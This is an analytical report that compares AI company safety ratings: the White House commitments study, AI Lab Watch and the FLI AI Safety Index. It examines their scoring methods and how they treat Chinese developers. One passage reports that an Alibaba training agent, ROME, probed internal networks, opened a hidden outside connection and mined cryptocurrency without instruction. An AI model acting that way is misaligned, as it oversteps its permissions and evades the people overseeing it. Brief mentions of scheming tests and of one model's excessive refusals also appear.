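### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what sixteen companies had done about those promises. They turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Meta 67% and Apple 13%. The average across all sixteen was 53%. They found evidence that Microsoft's own staff attacked its models to look for flaws, but none that outsiders did so or that Microsoft reported safety evaluations. The critic was therefore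 partly right, though signing the commitments was a poor guide to what a company would disclose.

Meta and Microsoft each got 75% for information sharing in this study, but Stein-Perlman gave them 0% half a year later. Every company earned one of the four points by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested models at the time. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because they had signed agreements that let the institute examine their models directly. Wang and colleagues gave no credit here for information that a company had only made public. That is a fair reading of a promise to the American government, but it makes the score almost useless to a foreign government, which may receive only what is public.

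The yes-or-no format makes each decision easier to check, but it can also give companies credit for work they haven't done. Half of the companies got all four points for labelling AI-generated sound and images, although they don't make models that produce either. Those four points add 13 percentage points to a company's overall score.

Wang and colleagues also give two different overall scores for Palantir, a data analytics company: 36.7% in the text and 47% in the detailed table. The difference is three points for protecting model weights, which the table counts and the text doesn't. The average score for protecting model weights is 17% without those points, as in the abstract, and 22.9% with them, as in the results. The error doesn't affect the leading developers' scores, and readers can find it only because the researchers published every score.

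### Counting what nobody knows

Stein-Perlman and Wang et al. both generally give a company no credit when they find no evidence. Mushkani (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, handles missing evidence more carefully. For his AI Pluralism Index (AIPI), he calculates one score that counts every unknown indicator as zero, a second that leaves the unknowns out, and a third that counts each as a full success. He also publishes the share of indicators on which he found evidence. The index measures how far the people whom AI affects can influence how companies build and use it. Although it doesn't measure safety, the same method could work just as well for a safety rating.

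Mushkani scored OpenAI 0.32 and Anthropic 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, counting only the indicators with evidence. Those were about 40% of the indicators for OpenAI and 28% for Anthropic. If the gaps were spread evenly across the index, OpenAI's score could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.73, and Anthropic's from about 0.06 to 0.78. These ranges overlap, so the evidence doesn't establish which company does better. AI Lab Watch gives no such range, so an official can't tell whether DeepSeek's 1% means that Stein-Perlman found bad practices or found almost no evidence.

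### Relying on one person

One well-informed person can do some things better than a checklist. Stein-Perlman read the companies' test reports closely and noticed that Anthropic had called a biology test too easy to rule out danger, then failed to mention this when it reported on its next models. Anthropic would have earned the point both times on a yes-or-no indicator for publishing safety evaluations. Stein-Perlman could also change the scorecard without waiting for a committee, and he had no funder to please.

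But nobody else scored the companies independently, so there is no way to know how much the scores depend on Stein-Perlman's opinions. The two people who scored the White House commitments disagreed on 117 of 480 answers, even though each answer could only be yes or no. Stein-Perlman's questions leave more room for disagreement, and he says his scores and weights are "largely judgment calls". He also gives scheming more weight than misuse and information sharing combined, which reflects his worry about an existential catastrophe but might not suit a government more concerned about hackers.

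Stein-Perlman's coverage also depended on what he happened to hear. In 2024 he made a separate page on companies' broken promises and other lapses of integrity. He explained in *New page: Integrity* (2024) that he had wanted to compare the companies' integrity there but gave up because he had little confidence in his judgement on the subject. When a reader asked about the short section on Google DeepMind, he warned that he lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and that his circle was especially aware of news about Anthropic. He would presumably find a developer in Hangzhou even harder to follow.

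When he launched the project, he hoped to find an institution to house it. He stopped updating the scorecard in September 2025, the same month that Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, an entry in a newsletter directory, gives for his last issue. Nobody took over the scoring, but other raters could still use what he had collected, and the Future of Life Institute drew on his tracking of companies' safety research.

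The scores were already becoming outdated. Until May 2025, companies had argued that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities. By late August, as Stein-Perlman noted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their best models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons. Their case for safety now depended on blocking harmful answers and preventing theft of the model weights. The scorecard still counted risk assessment more heavily than misuse prevention and security combined. Stein-Perlman might well have changed this, since he meant the weighting to reflect what currently mattered, but an official who consults the scores today is using his priorities from the summer of 2025.

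## The FLI AI Safety Index and its expert panel

AI Lab Watch depended on one person's judgement. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, instead asks a panel of outside experts to grade companies, using evidence its staff collected. It published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026.

### How the panel grades a company

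The Future of Life Institute chose nine companies, based mainly on whose models were the most capable on Arena, a public leaderboard, on 11 April 2026. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which is probably why it included Mistral. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in frontier research.

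Staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment (six indicators) covers the tests a company has actually run on its current flagship model, as opposed to the tests it has promised.
- Current harms (nine) covers results on standard safety tests, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (four) covers published policies, under the same four headings that SaferAI uses.
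- Existential safety (four) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (four) covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (ten) covers everything from publishing a model's instructions to taking a position on AI laws.

Most of the evidence is public. The institute also emailed the companies a survey on 20 April about things they rarely publish, such as how they protect whistleblowers, who tests their models before release, and what precautions they take when their own staff use new models. The institute says the survey has 35 questions, but the headings in its appendix add up to 34. For this edition, it reworded two questions to ask about companies' financial or other ties to their outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey,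 but the other four companies did not.

Staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and sent the seven reviewers a grading sheet for each domain that day. Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sharon Li are academics who work on making AI safe or responsible. Robert Trager directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, and Yi Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

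The reviewers graded only the domains they knew about, and each chose how much weight to give each indicator. One reviewer could base a governance grade mostly on a company's legal structure, and another mostly on how the company treats whistleblowers. They graded against a fixed standard instead of ranking the companies, so in principle all nine could have got an A. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

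FLI keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. This may help reviewers to be frank about companies they deal with in their day jobs, but it hides how much they disagreed. If a company has a C in a domain, every reviewer may have given it a C, or half may have given it a B and half a D. The institute reports that reviewers disagreed about governance at the lower-ranked companies. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there. We don't know how far apart their grades were.

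### The July 2026 grades

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
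| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

In risk assessment, two reviewers thought that OpenAI tested for the broadest range of dangers, and one praised Anthropic's tests of whether a model can do AI research by itself or scheme against its developers. But no company had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people do harm, on its flagship model. Almost no company had let independent experts review its evaluations, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had been using its model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it. No other company disclosed how its outside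 testing related to internal use, so OpenAI may have drawn criticism for a practice that its competitors share.

In the current harms category, Anthropic and OpenAI did best on the standard tests, but one reviewer described passing them as basic functionality. Real-world incidents lowered several grades. xAI failed after reports that its Grok model had generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale and that people had used it to make fake nude images, including of minors. Reviewers also cited lawsuits that blame OpenAI's chatbot and a chatbot linked to Google for suicides or self-harm, and a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety.

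On safety frameworks, the panel ranked the best-known American companies in nearly the same order as SaferAI, with Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but it put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. Reviewers were mainly concerned about who has the power to stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, Google DeepMind hasn't made clear which internal body could stop a launch without the executives' agreement, and Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge had undermined the whole industry's frameworks. The four companies without a framework each got an F or a D-.

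Existential safety had the lowest grades. According to the institute's summary, no company exceeded a C-, but the best grade in the table is a D+. Reviewers ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above the rest because these companies publish more safety research and support outside researchers, but found that even they had no explicit strategy. Much of the research is on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and one reviewer objected that detecting a problem doesn't prevent it.

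Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowers. These may matter to a foreign government because an employee who goes public could be its first source of news about a problem. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies. The mismatch was clearest at Meta, which had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

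The highest grades were for information sharing. Anthropic was the only company to publish both a detailed description of how its model should behave and its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything. OpenAI published only a description, and xAI published only some of its prompts. Reviewers marked OpenAI and Google DeepMind down for opposing safety laws while their leaders talked publicly about the dangers of AI.

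### Four editions since December 2024

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the first edition, covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), xAI and Meta. The institute added DeepSeek in July 2025, Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026. In the first edition, Anthropic came first with a C (2.13) and Meta last with an F (0.65). Anthropic has stayed first, scoring 2.64 (a C+) in July 2025, 2.67 in December 2025 and 2.66 in July 2026. The July 2025 edition had 34 indicators. The December edition had 35, because the institute dropped two that relied on one-off attacks on older models by the UK's AI Safety Institute and Cisco, and added three on voluntary commitments. The two new indicators in 2026 cover serious incidents and military use.

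Anthropic may have improved even though its score stayed steady. The grading standard is supposed to be absolute, but reviewers may expect more of a company as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B for risk assessment in December 2025 to a C+ seven months later, although reviewers still praised the same kinds of work.

### What a letter leaves out

Each letter grade stands for a number. A B stands for 3.0, a B- for 2.7, a C+ for 2.3 and a C for 2.0, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. The institute always rounds a company's score down to the nearest letter grade. In December 2025, for example, Google DeepMind scored 2.68 on risk assessment, 0.02 short of a B-, and got a C+.

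Averaging the letter grades therefore gives every company a slightly lower score than the one the institute reports. Anthropic's six letters in July 2026 are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but the institute reports 2.66 because it averages the exact scores. The difference is larger at the bottom of the table because an F covers every score below 0.7. Mistral's letters average 0.12, while its reported score is 0.33.

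This would matter less if the institute still published exact domain scores, as it did in December 2025. In July 2026 it published only letter grades. It reports that OpenAI now leads in risk assessment, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a C+ in that domain, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI leads by 0.01 or by more than 0.3.

The same rounding explains why OpenAI's overall grade fell from a C+ to a C. OpenAI scored 2.31 in December 2025, just above the 2.3 needed for a C+, and 2.28 in July 2026, just below it. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as far, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C. The institute's July 2026 report gives OpenAI a C+ in the text, but the C in its tables is correct under the institute's own rule.

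A change of 0.03 can easily come from the panel rather than the company. Suppose three reviewers grade each domain, which was the minimum in December 2025. If one reviewer lowers one grade by one step, such as from a B to a B-, the domain score falls by 0.1 and the overall score by about 0.017. Two such changes would account for OpenAI's fall. Between the two editions, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left the panel, Trager joined it, and the institute added two indicators. The fall alone therefore doesn't give an official good reason to conclude that OpenAI had become less safe.

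### A campaigner that gives grades

The most common doubt about the index is that its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for AI regulation. The institute lists the index among its recent projects beside Protect What's Human, a campaign for such regulation. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, a press release by Cumming (2025), announced the December 2025 grades and included a complaint from the institute's president, Max Tegmark, that American AI companies lobby against binding safety standards. Low grades help Tegmark argue for the regulator he wants. According to Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, it would be like the one that approves medicines in the United States, and companies would have to convince experts that a model is safe before they could sell it.

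The institute replies that its staff don't give the grades, and that it picks expert reviewers with no conflicts of interest. This is a real safeguard, but staff still choose the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several panellists are prominent researchers and advocates who share the institute's worries. Krueger, for instance, has called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous".

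Worrying about AI risk shouldn't disqualify the people who study it from serving as reviewers. Their worries shouldn't much affect how they judge whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy, but could strongly affect whether they consider its plan for controlling a future superintelligence good enough, because nobody yet knows what a good enough plan looks like.

Two of the indicators overlap with the institute's own campaigns. One records whether a company has endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement against superintelligence. By June 2026, a few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed it, but none of the companies' leaders had.

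We can estimate how much this might have lowered their scores. Suppose the reviewers weighted all ten information-sharing indicators equally and gave a company nothing for the statement unless its leaders had signed. Without this indicator, Anthropic's overall score would rise by at least 0.06 to about 2.72, a B-, and OpenAI's would rise by at least 0.05 to about 2.33, returning it to a C+. The real effect was probably smaller, because reviewers could give the indicator little weight or ignore it. Anthropic got the best grade for information sharing although its leaders hadn't signed, and Z.ai got a D although its chief executive had.

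The other indicator covers a company's position on AI safety laws. In December 2025 the institute recommended that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reduce their lobbying against state laws, and in February 2026 it started its own multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state rules. The institute is therefore grading companies partly on whether they agree with it about legislation. A foreign government might still want to know which companies resist oversight, but this indicator reflects a company's politics rather than how well it controls its models.

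There is some evidence that the institute doesn't favour its supporters. Elon Musk supported it in its early years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*, and his company xAI has just received an F.

### Credit for answering the survey

A company that answers the institute's survey gets credit in two ways. Answering is one of the ten information-sharing indicators, and the answers also supply evidence for other domains. In December 2025 Google DeepMind had not published its whistleblowing policy, but the policy received the highest overall rating for quality of any company's because Google DeepMind had described it in detail in the survey.

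The cases of xAI and Meta suggest that answering the survey can change a company's grades. In December 2025 xAI answered it, described how it protects whistleblowers from retaliation and investigates their reports, and got a D for governance. In 2026 xAI didn't answer and got an F. Meta didn't answer in 2025 but did in 2026, and its grade for information sharing rose from a D- to a D+.

The survey can't explain everything, because other things changed too. Reviewers noticed that Meta had begun to take the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership, and they saw no sign of a real safety team at xAI. But xAI may well have had the same whistleblowing policy in both years, in which case part of its fall shows only that it had stopped responding to the institute.

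The institute's defence is that it publishes the completed surveys in full. A company that answers therefore informs everyone, including foreign governments that can't demand the information, and deserves some credit for it. That is a good reason to reward openness but a weaker one for combining openness and safety in a single grade, because an official who sees only xAI's F can't tell which of the two is missing.

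Tegmark believes the survey is also changing how companies behave. He told Axios that it was already affecting their internal discussions, and that more than half had taken part, although there was little or no interest at first. Both claims may be true, but participation has stopped growing, with five of eight companies answering in December 2025 and five of nine in 2026.

### The weight of existential safety

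Existential safety counts for a sixth of the overall score, like every other domain. It has only four indicators while information sharing has ten, so each of its indicators counts on average two and a half times as much as one in information sharing. The institute emphasises existential safety because it considers planning for existential risk a pressing need. It also says that the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover the subject.

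Some governments will find this persuasive and others will think it far-fetched, but leaving the domain out would not change the results much. Anthropic would get a B-, with an average between 2.85 and 2.93 over the other five domains. OpenAI would get a C+, and Google DeepMind and Meta would keep their current grades. The top four companies would stay in the same order. Equal weighting makes the whole industry look worse but has little effect on which companies rank highest.

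A government can't easily apply its own weights, though. One that cared mostly about hackers might want to count risk assessment and safety frameworks double, but it would have to work from the letter grades, and a single letter can cover scores up to 0.4 points apart, or 0.7 for an F. It would also struggle to find a domain that matches its concern, because evidence about cyberattacks is spread across risk assessment, safety frameworks and current harms, alongside evidence about quite different problems.

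### Claims that nobody can check

The institute acknowledges that it has to take companies at their word. For example, it records that Anthropic and Meta have substantially implemented their safety frameworks, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind are still implementing theirs. Its source for Anthropic is the company's own survey answer, and its entry for Meta has identical wording. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may be further behind, or they may have described their progress more modestly. The reviewers don't seem to have relied much on these entries, since they gave Meta's framework a lower grade than OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's.

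As a partial check, the institute uses news reports to find out about practices that companies haven't disclosed. These reports let reviewers compare companies' whistleblowing policies with how the companies had treated employees. But reporters learn most about companies that many people watch and whose former staff are willing to talk. News reports are much less useful for checking the security of model weights, because a theft might never become public.

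The institute lists several other limits of its method. Its indicators cover only some of the practices that matter and may undervalue those that are hard to document, such as whether employees take safety seriously. Its tests for current harms miss much of the damage that chatbots may do to people's mental health or to education, so it recommends treating good results there as a minimum. It also acknowledges that the panellists' backgrounds influence their judgement, and that letting each of them choose the weights makes the grades less consistent.

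These last two admissions are hard to reconcile with reporting overall scores to two decimal places. Z.ai ranks fifth, 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud in sixth. Without naming any reviewer, the institute could show which differences are meaningful by publishing a range for each score, or even just the highest and lowest grade in each domain.

### What the companies have said

The companies have said little in public about their grades. After the December 2025 edition, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told reporters that the company would keep improving safety and governance as its models advanced. xAI sent what looked like an automated reply, "Legacy media lies". Anthropic, Meta and the three Chinese companies did not immediately respond, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The American Bazaar quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company shares its frameworks, evaluations and research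 to help raise industry standards. None of the companies that replied disputed a particular grade or piece of evidence in these statements.

Mistral, which came last in July 2026, objected in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* that the index doesn't suit a developer of open models. It told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can build in the safety controls they need. It added that there is also a risk in letting a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone.

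Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One covers whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, which a company can hardly do once it has given away the weights. In December 2025 the institute also urged Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights. But the index gave companies some credit for open release that year because it helps outside researchers, and two reviewers objected that such releases might do more harm than good.

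Most of the panel's criticisms of Mistral were unrelated to open weights. Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework and hasn't done so. Reviewers found that its leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI, and Tegmark told AFP that the institute had contacted the company many times about the survey without an answer. A company can release its models openly and still explain how it manages their risks. Meta, for example, had published a framework by December 2025, when the institute was still asking it to be more careful with its weights.

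## How the scorecards treat Chinese developers

SaferAI's paper covers no Chinese company, because SaferAI scores only published safety frameworks and no Chinese developer had published one. AI Lab Watch included only one Chinese company, DeepSeek, which scored 1%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades three Chinese developers, so an official comparing Chinese and American companies has to rely mostly on that index.

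The table gives the three companies' grades since July 2025. Alibaba Cloud, which makes the Qwen models, has been in only the last two editions.

| | Z.ai, July 2025 | Z.ai, Dec. 2025 | Z.ai, July 2026 | DeepSeek, July 2025 | DeepSeek, Dec. 2025 | DeepSeek, July 2026 | Alibaba Cloud, Dec. 2025 | Alibaba Cloud, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | F | D | D- | F | D | F | D- | D- |
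| Score | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Risk assessment | F | D+ | F | F | D | F | D | F |
| Current harms | D | D | C- | D | D+ | D- | D+ | C- |
| Safety frameworks | F | D- | D- | F | F | F | F | D- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance | D+ | D | F | D+ | D | F | D+ | D- |
| Information sharing | D | C- | D | F | C- | D- | D+ | D |

### What the reviewers had to go on

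DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai all failed risk assessment in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute found no published tests of DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max for biological, chemical or cyber dangers, for scheming, or for the ability to do AI research. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a public test of whether an AI can find flaws in real software, but the institute did not accept this as a risk assessment. None of the three companies had a public programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses.

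The Chinese companies did much better on current harms, where outsiders run several of the tests. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 had the highest average of any model on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, 0.98 out of 1. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 had the highest score, 0.94, on AIR-Bench, which checks whether a model refuses requests that government rules or company policies forbid. But GLM 5.1 may refuse too much, because it had the lowest score, 0.46, on a test of whether a model stays helpful as well as harmless. DeepSeek's V4 scored 0.80 on HELM Safety and 0.78 on AIR-Bench.

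Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- for current harms, less than 0.6 points behind Google DeepMind's C. On risk assessment, they were more than 1.6 points behind Google DeepMind's C+. We would expect this pattern if the index penalised Chinese companies for publishing little. We would also expect it if the companies had trained their models to refuse bad requests but never tested them for more serious dangers, because the current harms benchmarks mostly measure refusals and other everyday behaviour.

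Reported incidents also affect the current harms grade. During a training run, an Alibaba agent called ROME probed internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency, all without being told to. Alibaba's firewall detected this, and the company's researchers described it in a paper. Reviewers thought Alibaba had handled it properly. DeepSeek had left a database with over a million records, including users' chats, open to anyone on the internet. It closed the database within about half an hour of a warning from the security company Wiz, but never replied to Wiz.

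For a foreign government, these incidents may be more useful than the grades. The ROME episode shows that one of Alibaba's controls worked, but also that its research team didn't notice the problem first. The DeepSeek episode is direct evidence of poor security, although it concerned user data rather than model weights, which DeepSeek already publishes.

### What moved the grades

Between July and December 2025, DeepSeek's score rose by 0.65 and Z.ai's by 0.50, while Meta's rose by 0.04 and xAI's fell by 0.06. So something seems to have helped the Chinese companies in particular.

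Chinese developers' own conduct probably explains part of how the scorecards treat them. In December the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai had shared more about how it assesses risk and had let outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. The institute also credited DeepSeek's employees with speaking more openly about frontier risks, and the company with helping to write standards for those risks.

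But the Future of Life Institute had also changed the index. By December it was giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, apparently for the first time, and reviewers praised several practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. It had moved the indicator on companies' dealings with lawmakers from governance to information sharing, where DeepSeek's grade rose from an F to a C-. It had also dropped Cisco's jailbreak test, which may well have helped DeepSeek, because in July the institute had urged the company to fix an "extreme jailbreak vulnerability".

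The panel also changed. All six reviewers from July stayed, and Yi Zeng of Beijing and Sharon Li joined. To have caused DeepSeek's rise by themselves, the two newcomers would have had to give it an average of about 2.97, higher than any company's overall score in any edition. This assumes that all eight reviewers graded every domain and that the original six gave DeepSeek the same grades as before. Such a high average is hard to believe, especially since DeepSeek still got an F for existential safety.

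However, not every reviewer grades every domain. If only three people graded a domain and two were new, an average of about 1.35 from the newcomers would have been enough. The institute doesn't publish individual grades or say who graded what, so we can't rule this out. We also can't separate the effect of the new reviewers from that of the summary of Chinese law, because both first appeared in the same edition.

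The change between December 2025 and July 2026 is easier to interpret. DeepSeek lost 0.55 points, Z.ai 0.24 and Alibaba 0.11. Yi Zeng was still on the panel and reviewers still received the summary, so a change in either can't explain the fall. xAI, an American company, also lost 0.52 points. The lack of published tests for DeepSeek's V4 plausibly explains part of its fall, but the departure of two reviewers and the arrival of a new one may also have mattered.

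### Z.ai's survey answers

Z.ai is the only one of the three that answered the institute's survey in either of the last two editions, but this doesn't seem to have helped its grades much. In December 2025 it got a C- for information sharing, the same as DeepSeek, which hadn't answered. In July 2026 it got a D, the same as Alibaba, which hadn't answered or signed the Seoul commitments. Z.ai had signed them but still hadn't published the framework it promised there, which may have cancelled out any credit it earned.

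Answering the institute's questions can also reveal a weakness. In 2026 Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had not commissioned any outside tests of GLM-5 before release. Its earlier promise to let evaluators publish freely means little if it doesn't commission any evaluations. The institute found no public mention of such tests for DeepSeek or Alibaba. All three companies got an F for risk assessment, so the grade doesn't distinguish a company that admits it did no outside testing from one that says nothing.

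The institute may also have given Alibaba credit for Z.ai's answers. The evidence it sent to reviewers lists survey answers on emergency response under Alibaba, which did not return the survey. According to these answers, the company can restore an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours, has held a full emergency drill in the past year, and has a round-the-clock contact arrangement with government agencies. The answers are probably Z.ai's, because it was the only Chinese company that returned the survey, and the institute praises its response to incidents in the summary. We don't know whether any reviewer was misled, but the two companies' overall scores differ by only 0.01, so even a small effect could have changed their order.

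### What Chinese law requires

The index mostly measures what companies choose to do and disclose. When the Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades in July 2025, it cautioned that self-governance and information sharing are "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture". It added that Chinese companies had less need to govern themselves because China already regulated advanced AI, while the United States and Britain had passed no comparable rules for frontier AI.

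The summary that reviewers now receive divides Chinese rules into five kinds:

- National laws and regulations are binding. They require companies to file their algorithms with the authorities, assess a service's security before launch, label AI-generated content and keep records of where training data came from. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service, and loss of a licence.
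- Local regulations mostly promote the industry. Shenzhen requires an assessment before high-risk uses of AI, but Z.ai is in Beijing and the other two are in Zhejiang, so the Future of Life Institute considers that the rule doesn't apply to their models.
- Technical standards are voluntary on paper. In practice, regulators use some of them to judge whether a company has obeyed the binding rules, so companies have good reason to comply.
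- Draft rules have no legal force, but companies often prepare for them. A draft Shanghai standard lists help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangerous abilities of large models, though the evaluation it requires covers only cyberattacks.
- Policy documents tell companies what the government wants. Companies that ignore them risk losing subsidies and political support.

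The institute tells reviewers that it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep their own voluntary promises, as in the United States, or to follow drafts and standards that aren't yet binding, as in China. It leaves that judgment to the reviewers. This is a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, but two reviewers could read the same summary and give quite different grades.

On one measure in the summary, text watermarking, which identifies writing as AI-generated, the institute gives DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba a "Yes" because a 2025 Chinese national standard requires labels. Among the other six companies, only Google DeepMind gets a "Yes". The institute notes that the Chinese government has acted against companies that break the rule, but it cites no check that these three follow it.

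### "Complete passivity"

In July 2026 the institute told all three Chinese companies that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for existential safety. It also told each that its rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment" rather than the company's own leadership.

If a government wants to know how dangerous a foreign model is, it has little reason to care whether the company made it safe voluntarily or because the law required it. A compulsory test is as informative as a voluntary one, and may be more reliable, because a company can't drop it when competitors catch up. The leading American companies have already weakened their voluntary promises to pause. On this view, the index should measure what protections exist and give a company full credit for those its government imposes.

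Chinese law doesn't yet require the protections that matter most here. According to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule or standard explicitly addresses frontier risks or specifies how to assess them. A company that does only what the law requires may therefore label its content well without testing whether its model can help make a pathogen.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a policy document without legal force, recommends that developers test safety regularly and check whether their models could escape human control. It also calls for attention to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. A company following this guidance would run such tests, but DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have published none for their current flagship models. The reviewers could therefore have criticised them by the Chinese government's own standard.

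The Chinese companies might run these tests and report the results only to the authorities. The index would miss them because it relies mainly on public documents. By contrast, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. An American company that obeys this law produces the kind of document that earns credit in the index, while a Chinese company can obey its own law by sending documents to the authorities in Beijing.

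This weakens the institute's grades as a measure of competence, but the companies' silence is still harmful, because a foreign government can't read the Chinese filings or count on Chinese officials to tell it about a problem. A company that wants foreigners to trust its models will have to publish something they can check, whatever the norms are in China.

The phrase "complete passivity" may also be unfair to companies that help write the rules. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that Alibaba had contributed to the binding national standards on watermarking, and that DeepSeek had worked on standards for frontier risks. A Chinese developer that wants stronger safety rules might reasonably think it can achieve more by serving on a standards committee than by publishing its own danger thresholds before the government has settled on any. But outsiders can't easily tell whether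 a company on such a committee argues for stricter or weaker rules.

### The Chinese AI Safety Commitments

Seventeen Chinese companies joined the voluntary AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, published the text. All three graded companies have signed the commitments.

The Chinese and Seoul commitments have much in common. Under the Chinese commitments, each company agrees to appoint a leader responsible for AI safety, set up specialised teams to assess risks, and regularly simulate attacks on its systems. Under the Seoul commitments, companies similarly agree to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to manage risk. Both also cover frontier dangers. In the sixth Chinese commitment, companies agree to assess how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and to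 prevent abuse in high-risk situations.

The Chinese text is less specific about severe risks than the Seoul commitments. Its second commitment is to test models' performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, which are mostly ordinary commercial uses. The passages that the Future of Life Institute showed its reviewers don't include promises to set a threshold at which a risk becomes intolerable, publish a framework, or stop work on a model that is too dangerous. Those promises make the Seoul commitments useful to outsiders, who can at least check whether a framework exists.

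Reviewers gave little credit for signing either the Seoul commitments or the Chinese pledge. One dismissed the companies' commitments as generic. DeepSeek, which had signed only the Chinese pledge, got an F for safety frameworks in July 2026. Mistral, which had signed the Seoul commitments but not published a framework, also got an F. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D- because reviewers also recognised their dedicated safety teams. Z.ai's Safety Center has more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate problems such as preventing jailbreaks.

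### Is the index biased against Chinese companies?

The three companies that failed in July 2026 were xAI of the United States, DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France, and the Future of Life Institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba both finished ahead of xAI, and Mistral, the only European entrant, came last. This order would be unlikely if the panel simply favoured Western companies.

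But the index could still favour companies that disclose a lot, which would hurt some Western companies too. None of the three failing companies answered the 2026 survey, and Mistral and DeepSeek have no published framework. Mistral's F is therefore good evidence against national prejudice but no evidence against a bias towards disclosure. The top four companies, all American-owned, answered the survey and have published frameworks. With only nine companies, we can't tell how much of their lead comes from better safety and how much from publishing more.

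xAI is a more informative case because it does publish a framework. It got a D for that framework and a D- for risk assessment, both better than DeepSeek's grades. But it got an F for current harms after the scandal over Grok's images, which suggests that the reviewers were willing to fail an American company for what its product did, even when it had published more than its Chinese competitors.

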